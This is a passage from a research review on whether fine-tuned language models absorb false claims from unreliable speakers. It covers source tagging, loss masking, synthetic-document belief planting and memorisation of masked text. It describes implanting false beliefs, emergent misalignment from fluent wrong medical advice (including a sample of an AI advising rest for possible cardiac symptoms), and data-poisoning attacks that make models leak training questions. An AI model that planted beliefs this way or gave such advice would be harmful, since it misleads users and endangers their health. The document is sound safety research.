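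In the second stage, some definitions carried a tag the model had never seen. When the researchers asked who the strings stood for, the model did better on these definitions than on those with the reliable tag, so it evidently hadn't learned to put special trust in the reliable source. The researchers couldn't explain this result. The model did worst on definitions with the unreliable tag, which is consistent with distrust. When the researchers trained on both stages' data together, the model did better on definitions with the reliable tag than on those with the new one.

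Li and colleagues found a similar effect with more natural attributions. Their biographies opened with "According to" and the name of an invented newspaper. For some people, two groups of newspapers gave conflicting details, and additional biographies with no source mostly agreed with one group. For other people, each group had a single biography and there were no unsourced ones. For these people, the model preferred details from the newspapers that the unsourced biographies had mostly agreed with in the first set. The preference was close to 50% when the unsourced biographies supported both groups equally, and it rose as the split became more uneven. With a nine-to-one split, the preference kept growing until about the tenth pass through the data.

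The model could also learn a less obvious cue. In another version, all the claims came from the same invented publication, and only whether the volume number was below or above 1,000 indicated which side the other text supported. When the other text supported novels over newspapers nine to one, the model's original preference for newspapers reversed.

Both experiments measured agreement with other training data, which may be false. If most of the unsourced text repeated Mara's errors, the same process would teach the model to trust her. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn of this risk, because conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings can also seem well supported.

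Li and colleagues' work provides independent support, but direct replications on models from 2025 or 2026 are hard to find. *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (2026) has a related design, comparing models fine-tuned with and without perfectly reliable annotations, but it examines dependence on a trustworthy cue rather than distrust of a bad one.

### Why tags can work when warnings fail

Penman accepts that models learn something about how reliable sources are, but argues that ordinary fine-tuning fails to connect an explicit label with this knowledge. The difference may lie in whether the label helps the model predict the rest of the training data. In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' first stage, a tag indicates whether a definition will be useful for predicting answers in other examples, whereas the warnings and respectable sources in Slocum and colleagues' synthetic documents had no such use.

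A small test by Krasheninnikov and colleagues fits this explanation. They skipped the first stage and replaced the random tags with "is" and "is not". The model's answers reflected the "is" statements more than the "is not" statements when it was asked directly who a string stood for, but did not do so when it was asked about the person's life. So even the plain meaning of "not" had a limited effect when the model had no other examples showing why it mattered.

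Measurements by Krasheninnikov and colleagues also suggest how the first stage changes later learning. In the formula for spillover between contexts, K is large when training on one context strongly affects another. After the first stage, but before the model had trained on the new definitions, they measured a quantity closely related to K, the cosine similarity between the gradient for a definition and the gradients for questions about the same person. This similarity was higher for definitions with the reliable tag. The squared distance between the gradients showed either no such pattern or the opposite one, probably because the gradients were also larger with the reliable tag.

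If this explanation is right, a model can learn less from an unreliable speaker without remembering that she made the claim. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the model's activations as it read a question, to predict which tag had introduced the relevant string. With the usual word order, the classifiers did no better than chance, so the model probably doesn't answer by recalling the source and discounting it.

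The position of the correction also matters. In another run, the researchers put each definition directly before its question, in the same example. The model learned to use definitions with the reliable tag and ignore the others when they appeared with the question, but this didn't change what it learned from new definitions. Records in which a correction always follows Mara's claim may likewise mainly teach the model how to read such records.

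### True text about unrelated things

Accurate text that mentions neither Mara nor any of her subjects could still help if the model represents truthful speakers in general. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed that models do this in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*. In their account, the truthful sources among the many in the original training text share features such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. A model learns to represent these sources as a persona, then infers from the context whether to answer as one of them.

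They tested this with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of myths and misconceptions. They fine-tuned Alpaca, an early chat model, on true answers to 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest, which concern different facts. Another model judged the answers.

| Fine-tuning data | Truthful answers to new questions |
|---|---|
| none | 39.0% |
| true answers to TruthfulQA | 74.4% |
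| false answers to TruthfulQA | 9.8% |
| TriviaQA, ordinary trivia | 24.4% |
| MS MARCO, ordinary search questions | 37.8% |

Training on true answers about one misconception made the model more truthful about others. Training on the ordinary questions didn't help, although their answers were also meant to be correct. The improvement apparently came from practice on questions where a popular falsehood competes with the truth. Ordinary web pages, such as an article about volcanoes, don't offer this practice, so it is unsurprising that mixing them into synthetic document fine-tuning doesn't stop models from believing planted claims.

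Part of the gain may also come from the model learning to answer "no". Joshi and colleagues point out that this is often right on TruthfulQA, because many of its questions contain a false assumption. On a separate set of 83 questions about misconceptions, truthful fine-tuning raised the score only from 54.2% to 59.4%, well within the margin of error, while untruthful fine-tuning lowered it to 30.7%.

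A second experiment is closer to Mara. Joshi and colleagues trained a small transformer from scratch on equations labelled with the agent who wrote them. Each operator had a true and a false meaning. For instance, the true meaning might be addition, so that applying the operator to 3 and 2 gives 5, and the false meaning subtraction, which gives 1. Four of the agents wrote equations with three operators, and the researchers tested what the model predicted these agents would write with a fourth operator.

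When each of the other agents in the data was either mostly truthful or mostly untruthful on every operator, the model extended an agent's record to the new operator, predicting true answers from the most truthful agent and false ones from the least truthful. When each of the other agents was truthful about some operators and not others, the model predicted false answers even from the most truthful agent. So a model may need training data in which speakers who err on one subject also tend to err on others before Mara's record on churches affects its predictions about what she says about mills.

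Classifiers could recover both the true and the false answer from the model's activations, whichever agent's equation the model was completing. Mara's sentence requires the same separation. The major difference is that the model could work out the true answer to an equation from what it had learned about the operator, whereas no rule would give it the year the mill really closed.

### Testing whether a model distrusts Mara

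Suppose a model trained on 500 of Mara's errors, each with a correction, gives the right answer for all 500. This doesn't show that it has learned to distrust her, because a model that had only learned 500 facts, or one that had ignored her sentences altogether, would do equally well.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues report two cases in which the training data also supplied the truth. When the tags on the definitions carried no information, the model still used the training answers to favour true definitions over false ones, regardless of source. In a smaller experiment with numbers instead of people, training on more than 12 questions per string could raise the model's accuracy on new questions about those strings to 99%, and the definitions and their tags then no longer affected its answers in either stage.

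To test for distrust, an experiment needs claims by Mara that the training data neither confirm nor contradict, and comparable claims from two other speakers, one whose other claims the data usually confirm and one with no record. The researchers should assign the facts to the speakers at random, so that no speaker's claims are more plausible than another's. They can then measure how much training raises the probability of each claimed answer when the prompt doesn't mention the speaker.

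| Effect of uncorrected claims on the model's own answers | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| equal for all three speakers | the model learned the corrections but nothing about the speakers |
| weaker for Mara than for the other two | the model discounts what Mara says |
| weaker for Mara and the unknown speaker than for the confirmed one | the model favours the confirmed speaker and has no special distrust of Mara |
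| weak for all three | the model discounts attributed claims in general, or learned little from them |

Asking the model what year Mara gave for the mill helps separate the two explanations in the last row, and is useful in the other cases too. A model that can answer this, but doesn't give her year as its own answer, has learned her claim without adopting it. If it can't answer, it may have avoided the falsehood only because it never learned the sentence.

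Even a model that passes wouldn't have learned when the mill closed. If it distrusts Mara, its answer should stay about where it was before training, because the data contain no year except hers. A test that scores only correct answers would miss this distrust, since a model that distrusted her and one that believed her could both score zero.

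## Experiments that remove part of the text from the loss

A direct test of masking would compare two copies of a model trained on records like Mara's, one with her words left out of the loss and one trained on every token. No published experiment seems to do this for false statements attributed to an agent. Researchers have masked users' messages, the openings of documents, statements placed ahead of a document, and the words that training changes most, and each experiment answers a small part of the question.

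### An attributed falsehood without a mask

The closest published experiment trains on both an attributed false claim and its correction, without masking either. The research note *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on documents about a false belief that Qwen3 supposedly holds. For example, a document might say that Qwen3 believes chlorine gas is safe for humans, but that the gas is harmful. The note used about 20,000 documents per belief, averaging 1,000 tokens each, mixed with twice as many web pages. The loss covered everything in the documents except an opening tag, so the model was trained to predict both the false belief and the statement that it was false.

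The researchers then asked 16 questions per belief, eight about what Qwen3 believes and eight about the fact itself. They varied the system prompt, telling the model that it was Qwen3, that it was Claude, or that it should role-play as Qwen3. They also tried a long Qwen3 prompt and no system prompt.

Under every prompt, the model showed that it had learned what Qwen3 supposedly believes. It gave the false answer as its own mainly when the prompt identified it as Qwen3, and most often when instructed to role-play. It adopted beliefs that could hurt a user, such as one about a toxic nickel compound, less than harmless ones. There were exceptions. For example, the model also claimed under the Claude prompt that the Great Wall of China is visible from space, a myth that must have appeared many times in its earlier training data.

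The researchers had expected the model to adopt the beliefs more strongly, and they describe the result as negative. It is encouraging for the Mara record, because the model learned someone's false belief from about 20 million tokens, without a loss mask, and still mostly gave the right answer when it wasn't speaking as that person.

Training on other labelled falsehoods has done much more damage. Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Negation Neglect*, found an average belief rate of 88.6% after training on documents with notices that their content was false, and 39.9% when the notices also gave the true version. But when the documents denied the claim within the same sentence, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win", the rate was 0% for one claim and 7% for another. The documents about Qwen3 also closely link the claim to the statement that it is false. In addition, they discuss a mistake instead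 of describing a world in which it is true, so they contain less supporting detail for the model to learn. Either difference could explain why Qwen3-32B did better, as could the differences in models and scoring.

Masking the loss in this experiment might have improved little, because the model already answered most questions about the facts correctly under the Claude prompt. Masking the words about Qwen3's belief could also have kept the model from learning that the belief was Qwen3's. The toy model predicts the same tradeoff when the data include a correction.

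When the model answered without reasoning first, the false belief showed up under the Qwen3 prompts within 500 training steps. When it reasoned first, the belief took more than 3,000 steps to reach the same score. Someone who tests a short run only with reasoning could therefore find no false belief in either the masked or the unmasked copy, and wrongly conclude that the mask makes no difference.

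### Masking the user's half of a conversation

Slocum and colleagues compared two masks on false claims, though nothing in the text attributed the claims to an unreliable speaker. They generated conversations between a user and an assistant that supported a planted claim, such as the one about baking cakes at 450°F. They then trained with the loss either on the assistant's replies alone, as is usual for chats, or on the user's messages as well.

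Training on both the user's and the assistant's messages taught the model the claims about as well as training on synthetic documents did. Masking the user's messages weakened the model's belief in the claims. The results appear in charts, so the size of the drop is hard to state.

This result doesn't show that masking a speaker's false statements protects the model from them, because the assistant's replies also asserted the falsehood and counted toward the loss in both versions. The mask removed only part of the exposure, and the masked text may not have contained the falsehood. In a sample conversation, a user planning a course for apprentice chefs asks for a reading list focused on temperature standards. The mask covers this request, which is reasonable and never mentions 450°F. The assistant supplies the number, calls it the definitive temperature and invents several reasons for it.

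There are at least two possible reasons why masking reasonable questions would weaken a belief. Other users in the data may take the claim for granted, in which case the mask removes some falsehoods from the loss. Or the extra practice on the topic may itself strengthen the belief, because the user's message comes first and the model has to predict it without any earlier text to draw on. A control that masked an equal number of tokens in the replies would help separate these explanations.

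If the trainer averaged the loss over only the unmasked tokens, the mask also gave each reply token more weight. The extra weight should have strengthened the falsehood in the replies, so it can't explain the drop.

In ordinary chat data, the more likely case is that a user states something false and the assistant corrects it. The usual mask removes the user's turn from the loss, so the model trains on the correction and not on the false statement. This experiment doesn't include that case, but it does include an assistant that agrees with the user's mistake. Masking the user's turn gives little protection there, because the falsehood is also in the assistant's reply, which the model learns to write.

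### Masking the start of a document

Slocum and colleagues tried several other masks to reduce salience while keeping the model's belief in the claim. Someone worried about Mara wants nearly the opposite, but these masks still show what can happen when a model reads part of a text without learning to produce it.

| Text left out of the loss | Does the masked text contain the claim? |
|---|---|
| a fixed tag before the document | no |
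| a short summary of the idea behind the document | probably |
| the first third of the document | often |
| an invented request that the document could answer | it may take the claim for granted |
| the same request, set out as a user's message in a chat | as above |
| the user's messages in synthetic chats | sometimes |

The right-hand column is an inference from how the researchers made the texts. For example, one invented request is for an article about the history of the "cubic gravity discovery", which presupposes that somebody discovered it.

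Combining masks with ordinary web text reduced salience, and some variants also weakened belief. The researchers single out two variants that kept most of the belief. One is the masked tag, which they adopted for their main experiments. The other is synthetic chats with the user's messages masked, mixed with an equal number of ordinary conversations. This second result seems slightly at odds with the earlier finding that masking the user's messages weakens belief, but they can both be true if masking reduces belief only partly.

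Masking the first third still leaves about 13 million tokens of the full set in the loss, well above the 1 to 5 million at which belief usually appeared. If this mask weakens belief, a shortage of text is unlikely to be the reason. A more likely explanation is that the claim already appears in the masked opening, so the model can copy it when predicting the rest and has less need to store it. The same would apply to the summary. None of the comparisons isolates this effect.

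Masking the first third is a fairly close match for a page that quotes Mara at the top and then accepts her date. The opening contributes no loss, but the remaining two thirds still teach the model that the bridge opened in 1990. A mask chosen by position removes a false claim from the loss only where the claim falls inside the mask.

### Belief and salience move separately

Many of the synthetic documents open with the false claim. A model trained on thousands of them learns that text in general tends to start with this topic, so it brings the topic up in unrelated conversations. After training on a false story about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, one model mentioned the drug in its advice on choosing a career in healthcare policy.

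Slocum and colleagues measured salience, or how often the model mentions the planted topic, by asking questions at various distances from that topic, including unrelated questions with words chosen to trigger it. They counted both true and false versions of the claim as mentions. Mixing in an equal number of web pages reduced the mentions. Adding the masked tag reduced them further, because the model could learn to bring up the claim after the tag instead of at the start of any text. Removing the web pages increased salience again. With both the web pages and the tag, the model still mentioned the topic somewhat more than the original model did.

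Neither measure strongly affected how deeply the model believed the claim. In a future test of Mara's record, a mask could stop a model from mentioning 1990 unprompted but leave its answer unchanged when somebody asks when the bridge opened. Counting how often the wrong year appears in free conversation would then make the mask look more effective than it was.

The researchers also asked models to identify the false information on which they had recently trained. Without the tag and the web pages, some models could name the planted topic. They named it about as often when the question called the information true, so they were repeating what they had recently learned, with no special insight into whether it was true. The masked tag almost eliminated these answers to a single question, though a longer conversation with a second model could still help uncover the topic.

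Two alternatives to the masked tag worked less well. Training on 8,000 documents instead of 40,000 greatly reduced salience but also weakened belief. In a small Qwen3 model, a very heavy penalty on changes to its predictions on ordinary web pages weakened belief only a little, but it reduced salience less than the masked tag did.

The most puzzling result is that belief in the planted claims fell when Slocum and colleagues included the tag in the loss, especially when the model had to reason about consequences or choose between full descriptions of the true and false worlds. Both versions used the same documents and included every token of the false story in the loss, so they differed only in whether the tag was included too.

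Learning to write the tag may make it a stronger signal, so that the model ties more of what follows to the tag and carries less of it over to ordinary questions. In the toy model, this would be an increase in c, the strength of the speaker signal. This is speculation based on a difference between bars in a chart. If it is right, masking the words "Mara says" while training on her claim would be a mistake, because it would weaken the one signal that distinguishes her claim from the model's own view.

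### When the masked text states the claim

Masking a false statement may do little if the text after it agrees with the statement. Sutradhar and Roger used training examples in which a masked block contains the false claim and the document after it treats the claim as true. They wanted the model to accept the claim only when the block contained it, so they also checked what happened without the block.

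Qwen3-8B was trained at three learning rates. With the claim in the block, all three produced about the same level of belief within 64 steps. With no block, belief stayed at the untrained model's level at the lowest rate, 0.00006, but rose at 0.00012 and 0.00024. The same text and mask could therefore produce a model that needed the masked statement or one that no longer did, depending on the learning rate.

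The other training data mattered at least as much. The main mixture included ordinary instructions answered by the original model, with no block, an empty block or a block containing an irrelevant fact. Chat rows like these made up only 5.6% of the examples. When Sutradhar and Roger trained on documents alone, the belief rate without a block was 0.56 even at the lowest learning rate and rose to 0.67 and 0.77 at the higher ones.

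These figures probably cover facts other than the masked ones, so they may not show that masking failed to contain the falsehoods. A model fine-tuned on one false fact in the ordinary way, with no block, scored just 0.10 on the same measure, even though such models do believe the fact they trained on. If the measure does cover other facts, the models trained on documents alone had become more willing to go along with false premises in general, which is a different failure from storing the masked claims. That would still be worrying, because it could affect facts that are absent from the training data.

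Sutradhar and Roger also tested whether the models could still distinguish real entities from fictional ones. They asked whether each entity was real or fictional and compared the probability of "real" for 24 real entities with that for 24 fictional ones, including Hogwarts and an invented river. Models trained separately on single facts lost much of this distinction, whereas the model trained on the full mixture, with each claim in a masked block, kept most of it.

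All of these runs masked the block, so they don't show whether the result would have been different if the model had also learned to write the claim. The mask may have helped, because when the block states the claim, the model can use it to predict the document, which reduces the pressure to change its beliefs about the world. But this model also trained on some documents about true facts and on the ordinary instructions, and either of these could have helped.

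These experiments suggest an easy control to add to the bridge example. A trainer who masks Mara's claim could include ordinary questions answered correctly without any mention of her, then test the model on both the bridge and some unrelated false premises. Without the second test, the trainer might mistake a model that had come to accept false premises in general for one that had specifically learned Mara's date.

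### Masking the words that training changes most

A trainer may not know which statements in a dataset are false, or which of them do harm. *TAME* (Masud and Parvez, 2026) chose what to mask by measuring what fine-tuning changes. It studied emergent misalignment using medical questions paired with fluent but incorrect advice.

They began with a Llama 3.1 8B model that other researchers had already trained on this advice, and scored each token of the replies by how much that training had raised its probability:

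$$s_i = \log p_{\text{after}}(y_i \mid \text{context}) - \log p_{\text{before}}(y_i \mid \text{context})$$

Here $y_i$ is the token at position $i$. This score is the same as Chlon and Huang's gain in bits, except for the base of the logarithm. The 5% of reply tokens with the highest scores accounted for 32% of the total increase among tokens whose probability rose, and the top 10% accounted for about half.

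Masud and Parvez then fine-tuned a fresh, smaller model on 6,849 of the examples. They trained one copy on the full replies, another with the highest-scoring 40% of reply tokens masked, and a third with a random 40% masked. The input text was the same for all three. The researchers repeated the procedure with Qwen models, then asked every copy eight non-medical questions, 100 times each, and had GPT-4o judge the answers. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

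| Training | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| loss on full replies | 8.6% | 4.5% |
| random 40% masked | 8.0% | 6.4% |
| highest-scoring 40% masked | 0.4% | 0.1% |

For Llama, misaligned answers fell from 69 out of 800 to 3. The random mask made no clear difference in either model. The loss is an average over counted tokens, so both masks raised the weight of each remaining token by two thirds. The change in weighting therefore can't explain why their effects differed.

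It is less clear what the successful mask removed. The random mask removed as many tokens but much less of the loss, because high-scoring tokens tended to be ones to which the original model gave low probability (a correlation of 0.68). The masked Llama model ended up close to the untouched one in both alignment and coherence, perhaps simply because it learned very little from the bad advice.

Masud and Parvez argue that the model trained with the targeted mask learned the medical content and missed only the overconfident tone. They base this on perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. On held-out bad advice, perplexity for medical vocabulary was 5.4 with the targeted mask and 4.2 with the random one. For a list of words expressing assurance, minimisation or generality, it was 29.4 and 8.0, respectively. The words with the highest scores included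 "completely", "perfectly" and "safe".

But the list also includes words that decide whether a piece of advice is true. "Unnecessary" is on it, and the high-scoring tokens include pieces of phrases like "isn't necessary". In "A scan is unnecessary", the falsehood is in "unnecessary". The medical word, "scan", would appear in good advice too, so a model could predict it well without having learned any false medicine. The study asked only non-medical questions, so its results don't show whether the masked model would tell a patient to skip the scan.

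The evidence for the tone explanation is also weaker in Qwen. Words of assurance were overrepresented among its high-scoring tokens, but most of this excess disappeared when the researchers compared tokens that were equally likely under the original model. The effect of the mask appeared in both model families, though each figure comes from a single training run on a small model.

The random mask's failure is the most useful part of this result for understanding false statements. When a dataset repeats a lesson thousands of times, masking 40% of the tokens at random leaves plenty of examples to learn from. Similarly, if a mask covered Mara's wrong year in some records but missed it in others, the model would probably still learn the wrong year.

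The scoring method itself carries over less well, because it measures what a model learns, not whether it is true. If the model doesn't know when the bridge opened, "1974" in the correction may score as high as "1990" in Mara's sentence. Masking the highest-scoring tokens would then remove the correction along with the mistake. The method could help find tokens worth checking, but somebody would still have to decide which were false.

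### Blocking a marker from the output

Keeping a model from writing a token doesn't require a loss mask. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, researchers invented a marker token for a context in which an AI may behave badly. They first trained a 120-billion-parameter base model on about 300 million tokens of documents explaining this context, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text. After general chat training, they fine-tuned the model on risky advice with the marker in the system prompt. They hoped the model would associate the bad advice with the marker and behave normally without it.

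This partly worked. With the marker absent, a model trained on documents about several kinds of bad behaviour gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model fine-tuned with the same system prompts but not trained on the explanatory documents. On broader tests, its average rate of misaligned behaviour was 17%, compared with 41% for the other model.

The researchers chose an invented token partly because a developer can block the model from outputting it, which prevents the model from putting itself into the context where bad behaviour is allowed. The block applies while the model is writing its answer, whereas a loss mask applies during training.

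Blocking a model from writing "1990", the year Mara gave, would not change what it had learned about the bridge. If asked how old the bridge was in 2000, the model could still answer ten. The block would also prevent it from reporting Mara's claim or writing 1990 where that year is correct.

The drop in misalignment didn't reliably appear in models of 30 billion and 550 billion parameters from the same family. Prompts resembling those used in the risky-advice training also brought back some of the bad behaviour, even without the marker. A plain system prompt describing the assistant as one that gives dangerous advice worked better overall and needed no special documents or invented token.

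A speaker's name is also a much weaker cue than this marker. Mara's record doesn't explain who she is or why her dates are wrong, so it would not lead a model to treat her name as a warning. The explanatory documents gave the marker its meaning. With the same system prompts but without those documents, the model was no less misaligned than one fine-tuned without any intervention.

The documents resemble the Mara record more closely than the marker does. In one of them, a user describes jaw pain and heaviness in the left arm, and an AI in the special context recommends rest and ibuprofen. A researcher then explains in a note that these symptoms can be signs of a cardiac emergency and that the AI would normally send the user for urgent care. The document therefore contains both a false statement attributed to an agent and a correction. The published tests measure whether the model goes on to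 give bad advice, not whether it has learned the false claim that jaw pain is harmless. The researchers have released materials from the project, so others may be able to ask the existing models about jaw pain without training new ones.

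## What models still learn from masked text

Masking removes a false statement from the loss but leaves it in the model's input, where gradients from later tokens still pass through it. No published experiment seems to test whether this route alone can teach a model a false belief. But privacy researchers have looked for traces of masked text, because the user messages that chat training usually masks can contain names, medical details and other secrets. Developers of agents have a related interest, since their training data consist largely of masked tool results.

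### Secret codes in the input

Schwarzschild and colleagues used canaries, which are made-up secrets that researchers insert into training data to check later whether the model gives them away. They trained Qwen3 models of four sizes to rewrite rough emails in a formal style. In 64 of the emails, the sender had a four-digit code. The loss covered only the rewritten email, which always included the code, so the versions differed only in the masked input:

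| Version | Code in the masked input | Code in the reply |
|---|---|---|
| visible | written out | written out |
| encoded | in binary, or as a series of fruit names | written out |
| redacted | replaced by "[redacted]" | written out |

After training, the researchers hid the code from the input in every version and tested whether the model could still produce it. They also ranked the right code among all 10,000 possible codes by the probability the model gave to each, and calculated its exposure:

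$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 10{,}000 - \log_2(\text{rank})$$

Exposure is 13.29 for a code ranked first and 1 for a code in the middle of the ranking, which is where a code would typically fall if the model had learned nothing.

When each canary appeared 64 times, the models trained on redacted inputs recovered all 64 codes, and the models trained on visible or encoded inputs recovered none. All of them had been trained on writing each code 64 times. The models whose inputs showed the code had learned to copy it, and when the researchers put a different code in the input, these models wrote the new one.

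The same contrast appeared in more realistic tasks. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, learned to classify bank customers' questions. Its median exposure was still below 1.2 after 64 appearances when the codes were visible, but reached the maximum by 16 appearances when they were redacted. A model that read codes from screenshots had a median exposure of 1.39 after 128 appearances with the code visible. With the code redacted, its median exposure reached 14.29, the maximum for that test, after only four appearances.

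Every code was also in the reply, so these runs don't test whether a model learns a secret that appears only in masked text. They test how masked text changes what the model learns from the rest of the record, and the effect is large. Suppose Mara's sentence gives 1990 and a later sentence, which counts toward the loss, repeats the year. The model can copy the year if the trainer masks her sentence, but not if the trainer deletes it. Deleting a false statement could therefore do more harm than masking it, unless the trainer also removes the text that depends on it.

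Encoded codes fell between the two extremes. The email models never recovered one exactly at 64 appearances, but from 16 appearances onwards these codes generally ranked higher than the visible ones had. In the screenshot task, the researchers made the code harder to work out from the image. At four appearances, reversing the order of its characters left exposure between 1.2 and 1.9, shifting each character four places along the alphabet or the digits raised it to 3.05, and doing both raised it to 8.76. Schwarzschild and colleagues suggest that a model might store less if it can already do the conversion. By this reasoning, the easy subtraction behind "tenth anniversary" should be close to plain copying.

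### Masked text as a cue

The encoded codes are also the clearest evidence that masked text can change the weights in a way specific to that text. Before training, two of the Qwen3 models could not convert any codes from binary or fruit names under the test prompt. After 64 appearances, both gave the right code for all 64 encoded strings they had trained on.

The two models had mostly not learned the conversion. When the researchers tested them on 256 new codes, neither model got any of the binary codes right, and one got four of the fruit-name codes right and the other five. They usually got the first digit right, so they had learned part of the pattern. But when the researchers moved a familiar string into a different sender's email, the models still tended to give the code that belonged to the string. Both did this in all 64 tests with fruit names, and in 58 and 53 of the 64 tests with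 binary.

So the models had learned what followed particular pieces of text without being trained to write those pieces themselves. If a correction always follows Mara's masked sentence, a model could similarly learn to answer "1974" only when it reads her claim.

The canaries also show why two copies of a model trained with different masks need the same records in the same order. Otherwise, a difference caused by the records or their order could look like an effect of the mask. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, moving the same eight appearances of each canary from the first fifth of training to the last raised median exposure from 3.26 to 6.80. In GPT-OSS-20B, with a learning rate that fell during training, exposure was lower for late appearances (1.32) than for early ones (8.76). Adding other canaries to the data could also raise exposure.

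### Questions left out of the loss

In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) come closer to testing what models learn from text that appears only in masked input. They fine-tuned models on about 5,000 mathematics and programming questions with answers, then measured how many questions they could recover from the finished model. They trained one copy on both the questions and the answers, and masked the questions for another. A question counted as recovered if some output matched it almost word for word.

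| Model and dataset | Before fine-tuning | Loss on all text | Loss on answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, OpenMathInstruct | 0.51% | 1.84% | 1.19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, OpenMathInstruct | 0.36% | 2.31% | 0.93% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, AceReason | 0.34% | 1.19% | 0.61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AceReason | 0.00% | 1.90% | 0.61% |

Masking lowered recovery in all four cases, but 29% to 51% of the increase from fine-tuning remained. The absolute numbers are small; 0.61%, for example, is about 31 questions. The same pattern held when models recovered a question's meaning in different words. For Llama on AceReason, this kind of recovery rose from zero before fine-tuning to 3.79% with the loss on all text and 1.88% with the questions masked.

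The paper mainly studies an attacker who adds a few examples to the training data to make the model leak more. Masking also weakened this attack, reducing near-verbatim recovery in the worst case for mathematics from 6.48% to 1.70%.

An earlier paper, *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025), found that masking worked completely. In the attack it studied, a malicious supplier tampers with a model before somebody else fine-tunes it, so that the model later outputs the fine-tuning questions. Extraction became infeasible when the fine-tuning loss left out the questions. The paper's explanation is that the model can't memorise text without a loss on it.

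Furukawa and Oprea's results seem to contradict this explanation, but a model could reproduce masked questions without memorising the masked text. Worked solutions often restate the problem, and the restatement counts toward the loss. Training on the answers also teaches the model what kind of question belongs to the dataset, which could lead it to produce questions it learned in its original training. One of the recovered questions published in the paper, from a model trained without a mask, is a standard programming exercise about suggesting products as a user types, and it may well have been in the original model's training data.

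A useful control would be a set of questions from the same source that the model never trained on. If the model produced these as often as the masked questions, the test would give no evidence that it had memorised the masked ones. Without this control, the 0.61% is an upper limit on how much of the masked text the Llama model memorised, as measured by this test, and could be a considerable overestimate.

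### Names in hospital records

Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, studied personal names that appear in a model's input but play no part in its task. Their largest private dataset has 26,306 German hospital discharge letters, from which models learned to write a follow-up plan. The names were not in the training targets, so the loss did not cover them if it followed the usual convention of masking the input.

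The researchers gave each model the text that came before a name and checked whether its most likely continuation was that name. They tested seven models with 1 billion to 12 billion parameters. After fine-tuning, the number of names recovered rose in two models, fell in three and stayed the same in two. Gemma 3 12B, for example, recovered 51 names before fine-tuning on the letters and 40 afterwards. Models can evidently predict some names from the surrounding text, so recovering a name does not prove that a model memorised it.

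A more sensitive measure, the probability the model gave to the tokens of the names, did clearly rise after fine-tuning. This could mean that the model had learned something about these patients, or only where names appear in German hospital letters and what they tend to look like. Running the same test on names from letters outside the training set would help tell these apart.

How often a name appeared explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the model produced it. Names in the letters' headers were among the most frequent, but the model memorised them only at a learning rate about ten times higher. Szep and colleagues suspect that a name's usefulness for the task matters more than repetition. This fits the argument that training shapes a masked token's representation only to the extent that it helps predict the tokens included in the loss. Mara's date would help predict a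 correction or endorsement of it, so the model may retain more from her sentence than from a name in a letterhead.

### Recall is not belief

These studies measure whether a model can reproduce text such as a four-digit code, an exam question or a patient's name. None of these is a claim that a model could accept or reject, so the studies don't measure belief.

A model can remember that someone made a false claim without learning the claim as fact. For example, it may complete "Mara says the bridge opened in" with "1990" but still give 1974 as the real year, which is the result a trainer would want. Another model might have no memory of Mara's sentence but have absorbed 1990 from many pages that take that date for granted. It would give the wrong year for the bridge, even though a recall test would show no memory of her sentence.

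Recall and belief tests also use different prompts. A recall test often supplies the text around the missing words, as Szep and colleagues did, and recall may depend on that text. Belief tests use questions about the bridge in new settings, without the surrounding text. So if a model can't reproduce a masked falsehood, that is good evidence that it hasn't stored the sentence in a form the recall prompts can retrieve, but only weak evidence that its beliefs about the bridge are unchanged.

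### Learning to accept what the prompt states

Masked text can also teach a model how to treat claims of a certain kind, including claims it has never seen. Sutradhar and Roger tried to produce this effect with their masked block, which states a false fact before a document that treats it as true. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 10,000 such facts in 31 subject areas, with 200 to 500 documents for each, and then put new false facts in the block.

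On simple questions about the new facts, the belief rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. An answer counted as belief only if it agreed with the fact and neither the answer nor the model's reasoning mentioned the block or the prompt as the source.

The second condition matters a great deal because the original model sometimes went along with a fact in the block, but almost always said where the fact had come from. Much of what it learned in training was therefore to stop giving the source. In the example of Mara's record, this is like going from "Mara says 1990" to "1990". The model learned this from documents that stated each claim as fact, without naming a source, directly after the masked text.

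Sutradhar and Roger also looked for signs that the model privately regarded the facts as false. They used a Jacobian lens, which translates activations from the middle of the network into words. At layer l, it multiplies the activation $h_l$ by a fitted matrix $J_l$, which approximates the activation's effect on the final layer, and then converts the result into a score for every token:

$$\text{token scores} = W \,\text{norm}(J_l h_l)$$

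Here W is the matrix the model uses to choose its next token, and norm is its usual rescaling step. The researchers measured how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" came up while the model processed an answer, which they call the falsity readout.

In the original model, a false fact in the block raised the readout well above its level when the prompt contained no fact. In the trained model, the readout for a false fact in the block was near zero, no higher than when the model recalled true facts. When the researchers put false statements elsewhere in the system prompt, the trained models' readout was also lower than the original model's, though not as low as for the same statements inside the block.

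The comparison between models is reasonably fair because the original model was given the trained model's answers, so both processed text that asserted the claim. The lens was fitted to the original model, and training could have made it less accurate. But a lens that had stopped working would not explain why the trained model's readout depended on whether the same statement was inside the block. Models fine-tuned on one false fact in the ordinary way also still had a high readout for other false facts.

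A model with a low readout may not hold the belief firmly. When a user questioned the answer and then cited authorities against it, the model trained with the block gave up the false fact more often than models trained directly on that fact. Sutradhar and Roger also trained the model further, rewarding it for using the fact without mentioning its source. This raised the belief rate, but they warn that the test is less trustworthy when the reward measures nearly the same thing. They found similar trends in Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

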